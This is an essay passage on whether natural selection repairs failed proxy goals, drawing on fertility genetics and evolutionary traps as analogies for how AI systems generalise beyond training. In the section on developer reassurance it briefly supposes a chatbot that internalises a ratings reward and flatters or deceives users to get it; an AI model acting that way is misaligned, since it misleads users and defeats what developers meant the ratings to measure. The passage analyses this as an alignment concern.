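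So far, "scoring well" has meant having many children, but people disagree about what selection scores. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell uses total numbers. He estimates that humans score more than ten thousand times as high as a typical species of great ape. For him, failure would mean extinction or something close to it. If intelligence often led species to stop reproducing, he argues, there should be remains of other intelligent species that died out soon after developing technology, and nobody has found any. (The lack of remains could also mean only that intelligent species are rare, as someone pointed out in the discussion.)

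TekhneMakre objected that selection favours genes that become more common relative to other genes in the same population, whatever happens to the total. TekhneMakre imagined a gene A that helps its carriers have slightly more offspring, though each copy in the species slightly reduces everyone's offspring, carriers included. Gene B does the reverse, slightly reducing its carriers' offspring while helping everyone have more.

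Some made-up numbers show what happens. Let *p* be the share of the population that carries A, and *q* the share that carries B. Suppose each individual leaves the following number of surviving offspring, and ignore sexual reproduction:

| | Carriers | Non-carriers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gene A | 1.1 − 0.3*p* | 1.0 − 0.3*p* |
| Gene B | 0.9 + 0.3*q* | 1.0 + 0.3*q* |

Carriers of A leave 0.1 more offspring than non-carriers, however common A is, so A spreads until everyone has it. By then each individual leaves only 0.8 offspring, and the population shrinks by a fifth every generation. If everyone carried B, each would leave 1.2 offspring and the population would grow. But a non-carrier in that population would leave 1.3, so non-carriers would take over. Selection within the population therefore keeps A and removes B, even though the population would grow if everyone carried B and shrinks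 when everyone carries A.

Cannell replied that A could eventually fail by spreading too successfully, because a species that dies out takes all its genes with it. Groups that suppress such genes should then outlast groups that do not, and organisms do have defences against DNA that copies itself at the organism's expense. He also thought that measuring success by relative frequency gave absurd results, since a gene that cut a population from a million to ten, and ended up in all ten survivors, would get a perfect score.

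TekhneMakre did not deny that selection between groups occurs, but thought organisms were shaped overwhelmingly by selection within the gene pool. That seems right about how humans got their drives. Cannell's absurd result is a good reason not to want what selection favours, but it isn't evidence that selection favours something else.

Selection responds to differences between people, so it does nothing to reverse a fall in birth rates that everyone shares equally. If every couple on Earth had one child instead of two, the population would halve each generation, but no gene would become more common as a result. Selection could even spread traits that lower the average birth rate, as it does with gene A. A population can therefore be fully adapted to its conditions, in the sense that no available gene would spread further, and still be shrinking.

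Katja Grace, who researches the future of AI, has proposed a much broader measure. She suggests that natural selection in its most general form favours whatever tends to exist, including ideas, tools and rocks as well as genes. By that measure humans may be doing astonishingly well, because they have a chance of spreading to other galaxies and lasting a very long time. One reply was that this amounts to group selection. Selection will favour individuals who drive their own group to extinction as long as their share of the group keeps rising, and it gives no advantage to a group for continuing to exist.

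Another reply was that survival and expansion are useful for almost any goal, so achieving them doesn't show that a species shares selection's objective. TekhneMakre made the same point about Cannell's numbers. Humans invent technology for their own reasons, technology gives them power, and for now that power has led to more copies of human DNA. TekhneMakre argued that we should judge what people want by what they do when they are free to choose, and many of them avoid pregnancy.

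It is also suspiciously easy to find a measure by which one's favourite species wins. In *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting*, tailcalled points out that the ocean bacterium *Pelagibacter communis* wins by number of individuals, with about 10²⁸. Measuring biomass favours trees, while measuring energy flow favours algae and grasses. tailcalled knew of no measure that put humans first, but a commenter suggested the total energy a species controls, including the energy used in power stations and car engines.

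Another commenter couldn't see why this mattered to AI, since humans are evidence for the modest claim whether or not they are the winners of evolution. The commenter is right about the modest claim, but the correction argument depends on the choice of measure. Nothing has gone badly wrong by Cannell's measure, so selection has had no failure to repair. TekhneMakre's measure leaves plenty to repair, but a successful repair might not bring birth rates back up.

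The dialogue did persuade TekhneMakre to stop describing humans as misaligned with evolution, because evolution makes no plans and has no preferences about the future. TekhneMakre switched to "selection-misaligned", which describes an agent that came out of strong selection for one thing and tries to achieve another. Soares had already accepted that evolution is too incoherent to want anything, but did not find this reassuring. He suggested that an AI might regard human wishes as equally incoherent, and might not care about them in any case.

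### Is fitness a target at all?

In the discussion of tailcalled's post, Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI, rejects the assumption that selection aims at fitness, which both Cannell and TekhneMakre began with. He argues that fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait, and he thinks it's a kind of category mistake to ask how fit a whole species is. Selection favours particular traits that happen to be useful in a particular environment, and these change when the environment does. Pale peppered moths were common in England until soot darkened the trees, which made dark moths harder for birds to see, and dark moths took over. Pale moths came back after the air got cleaner.

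He gives the example of a breeder who likes pale moths. Suppose 36 moths have two copies of a gene variant for paleness, 48 have one copy and 16 have none. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third, and each breeding moth contributes a hundred eggs or sperm. The variant for paleness goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45. The other variant goes from 80 to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder is selecting for paleness, and the two fitness figures measure how strongly, so it would be odd to say that the breeder is selecting for fitness. The equations are the same if birds do the choosing.

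The biological literature gives him some support. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) compares four major definitions of fitness and argues that each can be used to measure the intensity of selection. The basic theory of evolution therefore doesn't need the word "fitness".

Sotala concludes that humans have mostly kept the traits that selection favoured, such as caring for their children. On his view, human drives have no single lost objective to return to. Selection may start to favour a stronger wish for children in the present environment and something else in the next. He also thinks this makes the human example less worrying for AI, because developers can train a system on one constant criterion from the start.

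The main reply beneath his essay was that each colour of moth, dark or pale, spread when it helped the moths survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction explain both changes in colour, so they are better candidates for the objective than any particular colour. The breeder's case differs because the breeder chooses paleness first and then arranges for pale moths to have more offspring, whereas with the birds, the state of the trees determines which colour does better.

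This reply seems stronger than Sotala's argument on the narrow question, because without reproduction in the explanation, it would be a coincidence that moths kept changing to match the trees. His account is still a good description of what selection leaves behind in the organism. Another commenter observed that selecting for fitness also selects for everything that gives the same results in the conditions so far, such as long fur in a cold place. A process that rewarded only fitness would still give animals traits suited to local conditions, and a process that rewards only helpfulness might do the same to an AI. Sotala accepts the weaker warning that a behaviour can persist after it stops serving the purpose it was originally selected for.

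### Which repair would reassure a developer

Developers want to know how an AI will behave in situations outside its training. Recovery provides almost no information about this, because a score covers only the situations tested. Refitting provides more, because the AI should do well in situations where its new proxy still correlates with the objective. If developers test it widely, those may include nearly every situation it encounters for a while.

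A new proxy can fail for the same reason as the old one. Maze training with red and blue doors rules out "reach red things" but not "reach coloured things", which will fail when the door is white. Doors in twenty colours would rule out most goals based on colour, but the agent might have learned to head for tall rectangles. Each round of training removes only the proxies that failed in that round, and one of the remaining proxies may diverge from the objective when conditions next change. More varied training makes this less likely, but the changes that matter most may be ones that nobody has thought to include, including some that the agent itself invents.

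In the discussion of Cannell's post, a commenter asked whether an agent that wants something close to its training objective will achieve much of that objective. Cannell's example was an ancient Sumerian who lived for the success of his children and kin, which was about as close as a person could get to wanting inclusive fitness before anyone had formulated it. The commenter thought that such near misses may be harmless in some cases and fail spectacularly in others, and that the risk grows as an agent becomes more able to reshape itself and the world. Someone who could move his whole family onto computers might do something good for them but bad for his genes, which a Sumerian with a plough had little means to do.

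Internalisation would hold up better, because an agent that wanted the objective itself would drop any proxy that stopped serving it. But its behaviour would still depend on exactly which objective it had internalised. The same commenter pointed out that the history of evolution is equally consistent with selection for copies of DNA molecules and selection for copies of the same information in any form. These two goals would lead to very different behaviour once computers could store people.

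A further difficulty for AI is that developers may not want the system to value its training objective. The commenter doubted that people would want an AI that explicitly desired any reward they could realistically write down. If a company rewards a chatbot for high user ratings, a chatbot that internalised the reward would want high ratings and might flatter or deceive people to get them. The company would be reassured by a chatbot that wants what the ratings were supposed to measure. Selection has no intended goal behind its score, so even a human population that had come to value fitness for its own sake would not be an example of learning to value the goal behind a score.

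## Whether selection is changing human reproductive drives today

To adapt human drives to contraception, selection would have to strengthen the desire for children. It can do this only if people differ in how much they want children, inherit some of that difference, and have more children when they want more. Researchers have studied family size in great detail, but they have much less evidence about the desire for children.

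### The breeder's equation

The earlier estimate of how fast a large-family type could spread assumed that every child turns out like its parents. Animal breeders need something more realistic, because a prize cow's calves usually give more milk than average but less than she does. They use a short equation:

$$R = h^2 S$$

The selection differential, S, is the difference between a trait's average among parents and its average in the whole population. Parents are weighted by their number of children, so a mother of five counts five times and a childless woman does not count at all. The response, R, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences whose effects add together.

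Some made-up numbers illustrate how it works. Suppose a questionnaire scores people on how much they want children, and parents score 0.3 standard deviations above the population as a whole. (In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) If the heritability of the score is 0.25, then

$$R = 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.075$$

and the average rises by 0.075 standard deviations per generation. A rise of one full standard deviation takes about 13 generations, or some 370 years at 28 years each. By then the average person would want children as much as someone who only just makes the top sixth today.

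The children lose the other three quarters of their parents' lead because it came from circumstances they do not inherit through genes, such as a good income or a happy marriage. They keep the remaining quarter, and if conditions stay the same, their own children will vary around the new average rather than return to the old one.

Heritability also depends on how much people's circumstances differ. If a government gave every couple the same income and housing, money would explain less of the variation in family size. Genes would explain a larger share of what remained, even though nobody's genes had changed.

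### Family size before and after contraception

We might expect family size to have almost no heritability, because variants that lead to more children should spread until everyone has them and no genetic differences remain. *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely* (Collins and Page, 2018) reports that researchers find roughly this in populations whose birth rates had not yet fallen. In one study of Danish twins, the heritability of family size among women was close to zero before birth rates fell, but as high as 0.4 to 0.5 while they were falling. Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half. If identical twins have more similar numbers of children, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes.

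The rise suggests that once couples could choose how many children to have, selection could act on differences that already existed between people, as the correction argument requires.

Collins and Page cite heritabilities of fertility of 0.2 to 0.4 for modern populations. One of the oldest estimates comes from Fisher, who found that a woman could expect 0.21 more children for each extra child her mother had, and 0.11 more for each extra child her grandmother had. A mother passes on only half her genes, so doubling the first figure gives a heritability of about 0.4. The effect roughly halves with each generation, as expected if it is genetic, although family traditions that fade over time could produce a similar pattern.

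In more recent Danish data on people born in 1968 and 1969, the 8.8% with at least four siblings had 15.1% of the cohort's children by the end of 1994, when the cohort was only about 26 years old. The figure therefore partly reflects how early people from large families started having children, and their share may have fallen later.

At least in rich countries, people who inherit a tendency to have more children do not seem to have fewer grandchildren as a result. Collins and Page cite a Swedish twin study which found that the genetic influences on the number of children and the number of grandchildren were identical. This is evidence against the possible objection that small families are a better long-term strategy because parents of two can invest more in each child, an idea PashaKamyshev relied on to defend couples who stop at two.

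The closest evidence on drives comes from an American study by Rodgers and Doughty, which Collins and Page also cite. It found heritabilities between 0.24 and 0.76 for people's desires, ideals and expectations about family size. This supports the claim that people inherit some of their wish for children, but predicting evolutionary change with the breeder's equation also requires a selection differential. If people who wanted four children had no more children than people who wanted one, even a heritability of 0.76 would produce no change in how many children the next generation wanted.

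Where contraception is cheap, wanting children presumably affects how many children people have. But the effect could come mainly from non-genetic differences in how much people want them. Suppose religion makes some couples want and have large families, while genetic differences in broodiness affect what people tell researchers but not how many children they have. Both the desire for children and family size could then be heritable without selection making the population broodier.

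### What the genetic studies measured

Geneticists can check for selection more directly by asking whether people with certain gene variants have more children. They rely on a result known as the Robertson–Price identity:

$$\Delta \bar{g} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, g)$$

Here g is a person's genetic value for some trait, and w is their number of children divided by the average number. If people with high values of g tend to have more children, the covariance is positive, and the population's average genetic value rises by the covariance in one generation. The identity leaves out new mutations. It also uses the number of children as a measure of fitness, which is reasonable where almost every child survives.

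Because no single gene has much effect on most traits, researchers use a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many thousands of variants. In the largest genealogical study described here, *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017) scored Icelanders for variants associated with more schooling. They weighted each variant using a study of nearly 279,000 people outside Iceland, then compared the scores with a national genealogy that is almost complete for people born since 1910.

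Among 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975, women had 0.084 fewer children for each standard deviation increase in the score, about 3% of their average of 2.84, and men had 0.054 fewer. The effect on timing was stronger, with women having their first child 0.59 years later per standard deviation.

Kong and colleagues then examined at what ages the difference in the number of children arose. When they excluded children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, the link between the score and the number of children disappeared. Women with high scores had fewer children than other women between the ages of 22 and 30 and made up for it after 30, but they did not make up for the children other women had had by 21.

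The researchers estimate that the average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade. At that rate, a fall of one standard deviation would take about 1,000 years. But the score explained only 3.74% of the variation in schooling, so it missed most of the relevant genes. If the full genetic component explains 30% and the unmeasured part behaves like the measured part, the true rate is about 0.028 standard deviations per decade, and the same fall would take about 360 years.

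Estimating the rate from living people is difficult because people with high scores tend to live longer. The researchers collected most of their samples between 1998 and 2006, when many older Icelanders with low scores had already died, so the older generations' scores looked too high and the decline too steep. The estimated fall was 0.018 per decade among everyone born from 1910 to 1990 and 0.012 among only those born since 1940. A separate calculation from the number and timing of people's children gave 0.010, so the two better methods roughly agree.

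Beauchamp's *Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (2016) found selection in the same direction among about 20,000 Americans of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. He tested genetic scores for seven traits, including height, body mass index and schizophrenia. The clearest result was again for schooling. Selection was lowering its genetic component by the equivalent of about a month and a half of education per generation, though actual schooling rose by far more over the same period.

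The most recent of these studies, *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (Hugh-Jones and Edwards, 2024), uses the same American survey but tests many more traits. It compares 68 scores for each of 8,827 white participants with how many children that person had. It also uses participants' number of siblings as a guide to selection in the previous generation, and the average number of children their own children had as a guide to the next. Scores associated with more children in one generation tended to be associated with more in the others, with correlations of about 0.5, so the pattern did not come from one unusual generation.

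After correcting for the number of tests, they found clear evidence that selection favoured variants associated with five traits: earlier first births, less schooling, worse self-rated health, smoking, and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A score for religious attendance, which one might expect to go with large families, showed no clear result, though a sample of this size could easily miss a small effect.

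### Selection for what?

None of the 68 scores measures how much people want children, and neither do Beauchamp's seven or the scores for schooling, height and schizophrenia that Kong and colleagues used. These studies are good evidence that selection is acting on living people, but they did not test whether it is strengthening the desire for children.

Selection for earlier births might reflect selection for a stronger desire to have children. A woman who badly wants a baby may leave education sooner and start a family at 20. Because researchers measured schooling and age at first birth, genetic variants that strengthen this desire would appear in their data as variants for less schooling and earlier motherhood. If so, selection is already strengthening the desire for children, but researchers have mislabelled the trait being selected.

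Kong and colleagues, however, suspect that the schooling score partly captures a tendency to plan ahead and put off rewards. They found that among women with the same amount of education, those with higher scores had fewer children, so time spent at university does not fully explain the effect. If they are right, selection is favouring people who plan less, and some of the extra births may come from carelessness. Those births would be a case of recovery without refitting.

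Hugh-Jones and Edwards test an economic explanation that does not require people to differ in how much they want children. Someone who can earn a high wage gives up more income by taking time off to raise a child, so people with qualities that employers reward have fewer children. The theory also predicts stronger selection among poorer, less educated, unmarried and younger parents, because losing income hurts them more. In the American data, selection was stronger among poorer and unmarried people, but not clearly stronger among less educated people or younger parents. Earlier British evidence fitted the theory better. If wages explain the pattern, cheap childcare could weaken the selection without changing how much anyone wants children.

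The main statistical problem is confounding, in which an outside factor explains the link. People with high genetic scores for schooling tend to have educated parents and to grow up in richer places, either of which could lead them to have smaller families. The British study, Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui's *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (2022), used 33 genetic scores from 409,629 people, but its basic equation leaves out many environmental and genetic influences on fertility. A larger sample makes the estimates more precise but does not remove confounding.

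Even with confounding, a variant becomes rarer if the people who carry it have fewer children for any reason. But confounding makes it hard to tell which trait selection favours, and whether selection will keep favouring that trait when circumstances change. In Estonia, for instance, selection on education worked in opposite directions in men and women, according to *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025).

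### Forecasts of the birth rate

If selection for larger families is strong enough, it should eventually raise birth rates, but it has not done so yet. The United Nations estimates that women worldwide had an average of 2.25 children in 2024, the lowest on record (Ip, *The Depopulation Bomb*, 2025). Two thirds of people live in countries where the average is below two. More than half of all countries are below the replacement level of 2.1 (IPS, *Will Low Fertility Rates Return to the Replacement Level Any Time Soon?*, 2025). The economists Geruso and Spears put the average across the 115 richest countries at 1.5.

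These figures are total fertility rates, which add up the birth rates of women of every age in a single year, so they can fall temporarily when women merely postpone having children. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, also look at how many children women have over their whole lives. They find that where this number has fallen low, it has not recovered. More women are childless, and mothers have fewer children. Policies that encourage births can noticeably raise the annual rates, largely without changing how many children women eventually have. Geruso and Spears conclude that persistently low fertility is a likely future.

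Collins and Page expected fertility to recover. United Nations forecasters had assumed that fertility in countries with low birth rates would move around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced that assumption with the breeder's equation and a heritability of 0.3, which raised the median forecast for fertility at the end of this century from 1.82 to 2.21 worldwide and from 1.83 to 2.46 in Europe. The forecast for world population in 2100 rose from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion.

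The recovery is built into their assumptions. They assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, which is the spread one would get if births happened at random at the same average rate for everyone. When the average woman has f children under this distribution, the average child comes from a family of f + 1, because large families contain more children. The selection differential is therefore one child, whatever the value of f, and so

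$$R = 0.3 \times 1 = 0.3 \text{ children per generation}$$

With six five-year steps to a generation, fertility rises by 0.05 in every step. That adds 0.85 children between 2010–15 and 2095–2100 in a country that starts with low fertility. Fertility would keep rising at the same pace afterwards because the equation contains nothing to slow it.

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) point out in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that fertility in developed countries has not kept rising over the past half century, although the model implies it should have. The model allows what people want to change only through their parents' fertility. Hanson identifies the same assumption in *How Long Will Population Fall?*, noting that Collins and Page assume average fertility will soon level off near replacement, apart from the effect of heritability.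 Collins and Page acknowledge that they assume no new cultural or environmental shocks. They say virtual reality might lower birth rates further, though they think people may be getting better adapted to the kinds of change modern life produces.

*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) presents a model that allows for such shocks. People in the model inherit preferences about family size from their parents but pick up lifestyles from others around them. When a lifestyle with few children appears, it spreads quickly among people whose preferences it suits, and the birth rate falls. People who still prefer large families then make up a growing share of each generation, and the birth rate recovers. But if new lifestyles keep arriving fast enough, the birth rate can stay low.

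Arenberg and colleagues show that a population can shrink without any new lifestyles. They divide women into a high-fertility and a low-fertility type and count only daughters, so that one daughter per woman keeps the population stable. If F is the number of daughters a high-fertility woman has, p is the share of them who stay high-fertility, and no one switches in the other direction, the high-fertility group shrinks when

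$$p \times F < 1$$

In their example, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each, and 80% of those daughters are also high-fertility. That leaves 0.96 high-fertility daughters per mother. Low-fertility women have 0.33 daughters each, and a quarter of those daughters are high-fertility, which is too few to make up the loss. The high-fertility share of women settles at about three quarters, and the population still shrinks by a little over 1% each generation.

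The condition is much harder to meet for groups with very large families. If women in a religious community have three daughters each, the community grows as long as more than a third of the daughters stay and have families of the same size. Arenberg and colleagues reply that even high-fertility groups now have fewer children than before. Birth rates fell in 46 of the 48 mostly developing countries they examined. They also divided Indian women into 16 groups, and birth rates fell in all of them. Family size among religious Americans fell by about 20% between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s, much as it did among other Americans.

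Arenberg and colleagues' basic model describes culture better than genes. A daughter who leaves her parents' faith may abandon its family norms, but she still carries her parents' genes and may pass them on to children who want large families. The researchers acknowledge that fixed chances of switching do not fit standard genetics, in which a child's chance of having a trait depends on how common the trait is in the population. Their supplementary models, including one with two parents, relax this assumption and still produce declining populations. So inheritance does not guarantee that a population will recover, but these models do not show whether the genetic part of the desire for children is growing.

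### Selection hidden inside averages

Spears and Geruso argued in an earlier chapter, *With a Whimper* (2023), that birth rates already normal in much of the world could shrink the population enough to endanger humanity's long-term future. The blogger Jeff Kaufman replied in *Perpetually Declining Population?* (2023) that people would evolve higher fertility long before that happened. Like Tekofsky, he expects that birth control has created strong selection for the desire for children itself.

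He also explains why nobody has seen this in the birth rates of countries or religious groups. Every group is large enough to include both people who badly want children and people who do not. Those who badly want children could be becoming more common in every group while something else lowers birth rates overall.

Selection can make a strong desire for children more common even while average family size falls, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 20% of the women in a group badly want children and have 4 each, while the rest have 2, for an average of 2.4. If daughters take after their mothers, women who badly want children will make up a third of the next generation. Now suppose that rising housing costs reduce everyone's family size by a quarter in that generation, to 3 and 1.5. The average falls to 2.0. Without selection, it would have fallen to 1.8.

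Kaufman's reply weakens the argument that falling birth rates show an absence of selection. It provides no evidence that selection is happening, because average birth rates would also fall if the type keener to have children were not growing at all. Kaufman himself raises doubts, including that biology may have little influence on family size, or that it may lead people to have one child rather than none but not to have more. He suggested looking at twin studies, and the ones that Collins and Page cite largely answer the first doubt. Even if the second is right, the effect could still matter a good deal, since Geruso and Spears find that more women are having no children.

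There is good evidence that selection acts on inherited differences in family size, but it is still a plausible guess that selection is strengthening the desire for children. The genetic variants it has been shown to favour are associated with earlier births and less schooling, and researchers do not know how much a stronger desire for children contributes to either.

A study could test the guess directly by asking young adults how many children they want before they have any, finding the genetic variants associated with their answers, and counting how many children carriers later have. Comparing siblings would remove much of the confounding, because each sibling inherits a random half of each parent's variants. If the sibling with more of the variants for wanting children usually had more children, selection would be acting on the desire itself.

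## How reliably selection repairs misleading cues in other species

The correction argument treats human fertility as one example of a general tendency of outer optimizers to repair failed proxy goals. The human case can't show how reliable this tendency is, because it covers only one species and is unfinished. The contraceptive pill has been on sale for little more than two generations. Biologists have followed other species through similar mismatches, some of which are already over.

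### Evolutionary traps

A photograph published by National Geographic (2013) shows a Cuban tree frog lit up by a Christmas light it was trying to eat. Snapping at small bright things presumably helped the frog's ancestors when most of those things were insects.

Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman (2002), in *Ecological and evolutionary traps*, define an evolutionary trap as any case in which a cue that animals use to make a decision is no longer linked to its former outcome. An animal in a trap may die, lose a chance to reproduce or merely waste time, according to National Geographic's account of *Ecological novelty and the emergence of evolutionary traps* (Robertson, Rehage and Sih, 2013). Robertson and Blumstein (2019) reserve the term for the worst cases, in which animals prefer the option that is worst for their fitness.

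Contraception is a trap for humans by the broad definition, since sex no longer reliably leads to children. It may also be one by the narrow definition, because many people prefer sex that won't lead to pregnancy. But unlike the frog, which doesn't know what a Christmas light is, people have this preference because they understand what contraception does.

Populations can escape a trap in more than one way. *Evolution of parasitoid host preference and performance* models parasitoids, insects whose young grow inside other insects and kill them. When an unfamiliar host invades, parasitoids may lay eggs in it although their young can't survive there. They can then evolve either to avoid the new host or to produce young that survive in it. Both stop the losses, but only avoidance changes what the parasitoid is drawn to. A biologist who counted only surviving young would see recovery in both cases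 and couldn't tell whether the preference had been refitted.

### A race between decline and adaptation

A bad enough trap makes the population shrink. If adaptation stops the decline before the population dies out, biologists call it evolutionary rescue. The standard model comes from Gomulkiewicz and Holt, in *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?* (1995). It describes a population whose environment changes suddenly and then stays as it is, and it follows two quantities from one generation to the next:

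$$N_{t+1} = \bar{W}_t\,N_t \qquad\qquad d_{t+1} = k\,d_t$$

N is the number of individuals, and W̄ is the average number of offspring per adult that survive to adulthood. If W̄ is below 1, the population shrinks. The distance d is the gap between the population's average for some trait and the value that would be best in the new environment. Each generation selection closes part of the gap, and k is the fraction that remains. The two quantities are connected, because a population far from the best value leaves fewer surviving offspring:

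$$\bar{W}_t = \hat{W}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_t^2}{2(\omega+P)}\right) \qquad\qquad k = \frac{\omega+(1-h^2)P}{\omega+P}$$

Ŵ is the value that W̄ would reach if the gap closed completely. P is the variance of the trait, and ω is large when being far from the best trait value reduces fitness only slightly. h² is the heritability from the breeder's equation, and the formula for k is another form of that equation. If there is no heritable variation, k is 1 and the gap never closes.

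Two invented populations of 1,000 animals differ only in heritability. In both, P is 1, ω is 4, Ŵ is 1.5 and the gap starts at 3, so each adult initially leaves an average of 0.61 surviving offspring.

| Generation | Population if h² = 0.5 | Population if h² = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 441 | 385 |
| 4 | 341 | 170 |
| 6 | 381 | 85 |
| 10 | 899 | 30 |
| 20 | more than 1,000 | 11 |

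When heritability is 0.5, k is 0.9. The population stops shrinking after four generations and passes its original size in the eleventh. When heritability is 0.1, k is 0.98, and the population shrinks for twenty generations. In the model it then recovers from 11 animals, because the equations never produce exactly zero. Real animals come in whole numbers, and a few early deaths or a run of male births can wipe out a very small group. Gomulkiewicz and Holt therefore set a critical size below which extinction is likely. If that size is 100, the second population falls below it in the sixth generation and probably dies out.

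A larger population could have survived the delay. Starting from 10,000 animals with the same low heritability, it would have fallen to 112 at its lowest point, just above the threshold.

The model holds heritability constant, but small populations tend to lose genetic variation. In *Evolutionary rescue in novel environments*, Barfield and Holt tried a version in which heritability falls as the population shrinks. A population that started at 1,000 recovered. An otherwise identical one that started at 700 adapted more and more slowly as it shrank and never recovered.

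They also ran simulations that track individual animals and allow for luck. They put 100 starting populations, all produced under the same rules, through the same sudden change 100 times each. The chance of survival averaged 44% but ranged from 3% for one starting population to 98% for another, depending largely on how much useful variation each already had. New mutations usually come too late to help. In another set of runs, more than half of the extinctions happened by generation 15, and none after generation 120.

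### Black snakes and cane toads

Red-bellied black snakes feed mainly on frogs. Cane toads, which people brought to Australia in 1935, are similar enough to frogs that the snakes eat them, but they carry a poison that attacks the heart. Australia had no native toads, so selection had never favored snakes that avoided them, and a black snake that eats a large toad will probably die.

For *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator* (2006), Phillips and Shine collected twelve black snakes from places where toads had lived for 40 to 60 years and twelve from places toads had not reached. They offered each snake a dead frog and, on another day, a dead toad without its main poison glands. All 24 snakes ate the frog. Six of the twelve snakes from toad-free areas also ate the toad, but none of the snakes from areas with toads did.

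The researchers then gave 41 snakes a small dose of toad poison and measured how much it slowed their swimming. Snakes from areas with toads slowed down less, and the longer toads had been in an area, the more resistant its snakes were.

The researchers tested whether snakes could acquire either change during their own lives, using snakes from toad-free areas. They fed sixteen snakes a mouse or a lizard laced with enough poison to make them seriously ill. Afterwards the snakes ate that kind of prey as readily as before. Repeated small doses didn't make snakes more resistant either. Inherited change is therefore the more likely explanation. Black snakes have a generation time of about three years, so the change took fewer than 23 generations.

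The evidence for resistance is stronger than the evidence for avoidance. Resistance rose with the length of exposure to toads, but the two groups of snakes in the feeding test lived at least 410 kilometres apart and might have differed in appetite before toads arrived. Phillips and Shine point out that snakes in toad areas may have inherited an ability to learn from one bad meal, rather than a dislike of toads.

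Cane Toads in Oz's *Evolution caused by cane toads* describes a further change. Snakes in toad areas have smaller heads for their body size, so they can't swallow the largest and most poisonous toads. Smaller heads and greater resistance to the poison help snakes survive without changing their appetite for toads, so of the three changes, only the avoidance of toads looks like refitting.

Other predators exposed to the same toads did worse. Pettit, Crowther and colleagues (2021), in *Divergent long-term impacts of lethally toxic cane toads*, counted two species of large monitor lizard at 45 sites. One species collapsed when toads arrived and showed no sign of recovery at most sites, even though toads had been at some of them for up to 80 years. The other species was largely unaffected, perhaps because it had other food. Toads killed 48% of the death adders that Phillips, Greenlees and colleagues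 studied in *Predator behaviour and morphology mediates the impact of an invasive species*, and the population fell by more than 89%. Which adders survived depended on their behaviour and head size, so selection could act on these traits if enough adders are left.

Cane Toads in Oz notes that the toads have not driven any species to extinction. That is encouraging, but a species can survive without recovering, and the lizard populations that collapsed have not recovered at most sites.

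### The butterflies of Schneider's Meadow

The black snakes adapted in time, but a population of Edith's checkerspot butterflies in Carson City, Nevada, adapted at least as thoroughly and died out because of it.

The butterflies at Schneider's Meadow used to lay their eggs on a small native annual, *Collinsia parviflora*. Cattle ranchers then introduced a European plantain, *Plantago lanceolata*. *Lethal trap created by adaptive evolutionary response* (Singer and Parmesan, 2018) reports that caterpillars grew more slowly on plantain but survived better from the start, so females that laid eggs on it left more descendants. *Butterflies fall off anthropogenic adaptive peak and meet their doom* (Singer, 2011) puts the heritability of the preference for plantain at about 0.9. The share of butterflies that preferred plantain rose from 5% in 1982 to 52% in 1990, and by 2005 every butterfly tested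 preferred it. Offspring raised in the laboratory showed the same shift between 1982 and 1990, so the change was genetic. These butterflies breed once a year, so the shift from 5% to all of those tested took about 23 generations.

Then the cattle left, in 2005 according to Singer and Parmesan, or in 2007 according to Singer's earlier summary. Without grazing, grass grew around the plantain and shaded it. The caterpillars, which need to bask in the sun, got too cold. By Singer's account, the population died out within months. Nobody saw an adult from 2008 to 2012.

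*Collinsia* still grew in drier spots that the grass did not affect. The population could have survived if some butterflies had kept using it, but selection had removed the preference for it. The grass soon thinned out again, and in 2013 and 2014 checkerspots that fed only on *Collinsia* recolonised the meadow from elsewhere.

In 1993, Singer and Parmesan warned that the butterflies were coming to depend on a farming practice that people could change faster than the butterflies could evolve, as they recall in the UT Jackson School of Geosciences' *Rapid Evolution Fails to Save Butterflies from Extinction*.

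Selection worked as the breeder's equation predicts. The butterflies had abundant heritable variation, and those that preferred plantain had a steady advantage. But selection favoured plantain because it was the better plant under grazing, so the new preference was a proxy that worked only while grazing continued. The speed of the change increased the harm, because a population that changed more slowly would still have had some butterflies on *Collinsia* when the cattle left.

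Singer describes another population, at Rabbit Meadow in California, that adapted only partway to a new food plant. In the 1970s, loggers' fires fertilised patches of ground, and another species of *Collinsia* began to live longer there. The butterflies evolved a preference for it over their old food plant, but they never evolved to choose young plants over old ones. When the plants became uneven in quality, butterflies that used them did badly, and around 1999 the population stopped using the species. Yet in field experiments, butterflies from a site where they were used to this *Collinsia* did better on it than local butterflies did on any plant, so a better adaptation was possible but had not evolved in time.

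### Conditions for rescue

*Modeling evolutionary rescue* (Uecker, Osmond et al., 2026) reviews the theory and the experiments. In most models, rescue is more likely when the population is large, when it already has plenty of useful genetic variation, when the environmental change is small or slow, and when the population could grow quickly once adapted. Experiments, mostly in microbes, broadly support the first three. In 1887, for instance, an experimenter found that protists could adapt to heat only if he raised the temperature slowly enough. Uecker and colleagues know of no experiment on the importance of growth rate.

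In one experiment, yeast exposed to high salt declined and then recovered, much as Gomulkiewicz and Holt's model predicts. The researchers could calculate how large a population needed to be to recover. For example, if one cell in a million can already tolerate the salt, a population of ten million will probably contain several such cells, while a population of ten thousand will probably contain none.

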